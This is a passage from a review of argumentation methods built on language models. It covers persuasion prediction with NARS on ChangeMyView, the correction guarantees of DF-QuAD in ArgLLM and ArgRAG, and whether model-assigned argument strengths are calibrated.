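Predictability runs from 0 for the least expected argument in the debate to 1 for the most expected. The adjusted score is cut off at 0 and 1. If the average is 0.5 and two arguments both have a prompted score of 0.6, the most predictable one starts at 0.9 and the least predictable at 0.3. This adjustment may help to spot a garbled extraction, but it also raises the scores of clichés and lowers those of original arguments. Alfano and colleagues consider the resulting distribution more meaningful than prompted scores. They validated the method on ten short debates that they created themselves, with about ten arguments each, which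 is little evidence of how it would work on long or disorderly discussions.

### Predicting persuasion

In *Have You Been Convinced?*, Bhargava, Tonelli and Martín-Rodilla (2026) tested their system, NARS, on long discussions from ChangeMyView, where posters award a "delta" to someone who changes their view. NARS uses language models to split each discussion into short units, find the attacks and supports between them, and identify the poster's main opinion. A gradual semantics then recalculates the units' strengths until they settle. If the strength of the main opinion changes by at least 0.3, NARS predicts that the poster was persuaded.

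The final dataset has 384 discussions, with 24,407 argumentative units and 48,166 relations. The poster awarded a delta in 202 of the discussions. AUC in the table measures how well a method ranks persuasive discussions above the others, where 0.5 is random guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARS, all arguments start at 1 | 55.2% | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| NARS, vote among four ways of setting initial strengths | 49.7% | 0.57 | 0.51 |
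| Logistic regression on four simple features | 53.9% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, discussion only | 49.1% | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-oss 20B, discussion only | 46.7% | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The table gives little support for Bhargava and colleagues' conclusion that NARS moderately outperforms the simple baselines. Logistic regression, which uses features such as the number of attacks on the main opinion, has a higher AUC than any version of NARS, and its F1 is within 0.01 of the best version's. Predicting persuasion every time would give an F1 of 0.69, higher than that of any method in the table. The language models have low F1 scores because they rarely predict persuasion, and adding the argument graph to their prompts barely helped.

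NARS had two recurring problems. First, supporting arguments greatly outnumbered attacks, and tripling the weight of the attacks made little difference. Second, in long chains, the effect of a distant attack faded before it reached the main opinion. The decision rule is also flawed because it counts a change in either direction, so an opinion that becomes stronger can count as one the poster abandoned, unless its strength starts at 1 and can only fall.

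Setting the initial strengths by relevance or position in the graph did not reliably beat giving every argument the same strength. Bhargava and colleagues consider these initial strengths the main bottleneck.

### Correcting a verdict

Systems with a threshold are *contestable*, meaning that a user can change a strength or a relation and the program recalculates the verdict. Freedman and colleagues prove two guarantees for DF-QuAD on tree-shaped graphs. First, raising the initial strength of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the initial strength of an argument on the other side never increases it. Second, the same holds for adding an argument to either side. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as being on the claim's side.

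These guarantees allow a correction to have no effect. Suppose a claim has two attackers with strengths 1 and 0.9. Their combined strength under DF-QuAD is 1, even if the user lowers the second attacker's strength to 0.1. Quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the guarantees, which require the claim's strength to change.

The published tests of corrections are individual examples. In one, ArgLLM wrongly rejects a claim because of a fallacious attack with strength 0.9. Lowering that strength to 0.5 produces the correct verdict. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, ArgRAG accepts a claim with two supporting passages and one contradicting passage. A user who knows the quality of the studies changes one supporter's initial strength to 0.1 and the attacker's to 0.9. The passages' final strengths then sum to 0.09 + 0.5 − 0.89 = −0.30, with the attacker counted as negative. The claim's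 strength falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.083) = 0.46, and ArgRAG rejects it.

In both examples, the person making the correction is right. The guarantees also hold when the person is wrong, so a user who lowers the strength of a sound argument can turn a correct verdict into an incorrect one. Freedman and colleagues planned evaluations with people but did not include any. A useful test would measure how often users find the faulty argument and whether their corrections make the verdicts more accurate overall.

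The guarantees do not cover Qlt-Arg or other systems in which a language model determines the final answer. A user can correct a credibility score and so change the grounded extension, but that model may still give the same answer, or change it for a reason unrelated to the correction.

### Whether the initial strengths are reliable

A user can check every step from the initial strengths to the verdict, but not how a language model arrived at an initial strength of 0.85. It would help to know that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 85% of arguments scored 0.85 are valid. Freedman and colleagues' prompt asks for well-calibrated estimates, but they tested the scores only through the accuracy of the final verdicts. They doubted that human ratings would be a good standard, since people would probably disagree about how strong an argument is.

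*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) also used verdict accuracy to compare ways of estimating a model's confidence within ArgLLM. Asking the model for a number produced more accurate verdicts than considerably more complex methods. This supports the usual practice, but a system with badly calibrated scores can still reach the right verdict if the better argument gets the higher score.

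Other scores gave mixed results. In ArgRAG, using the search program's relevance scores as initial strengths was less accurate than giving every passage an initial strength of 0.5, probably because a passage can closely match a claim and still be false. Han and colleagues instead used a decision model's scores in ArgRAG. With five passages, this raised accuracy from 63.5% to 68.0% on AVeriTeC, but only from 68.7% to 69.1% on CONFACT.

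Errors in these scores may also systematically favour the wrong side. Wang, Li and Zhu (2026) found in *Can LLMs Really Judge?* that language models are susceptible to plausible misinformation in tasks that depend on knowledge. If a model writes a convincing false argument and then gives it a high score, the formal semantics will count it at full strength. Further arguments from the same model may repeat the error, and DF-QuAD would treat the repetitions as independent support. A user who lacks the relevant knowledge may also find the false argument convincing, even if they can inspect the whole graph.
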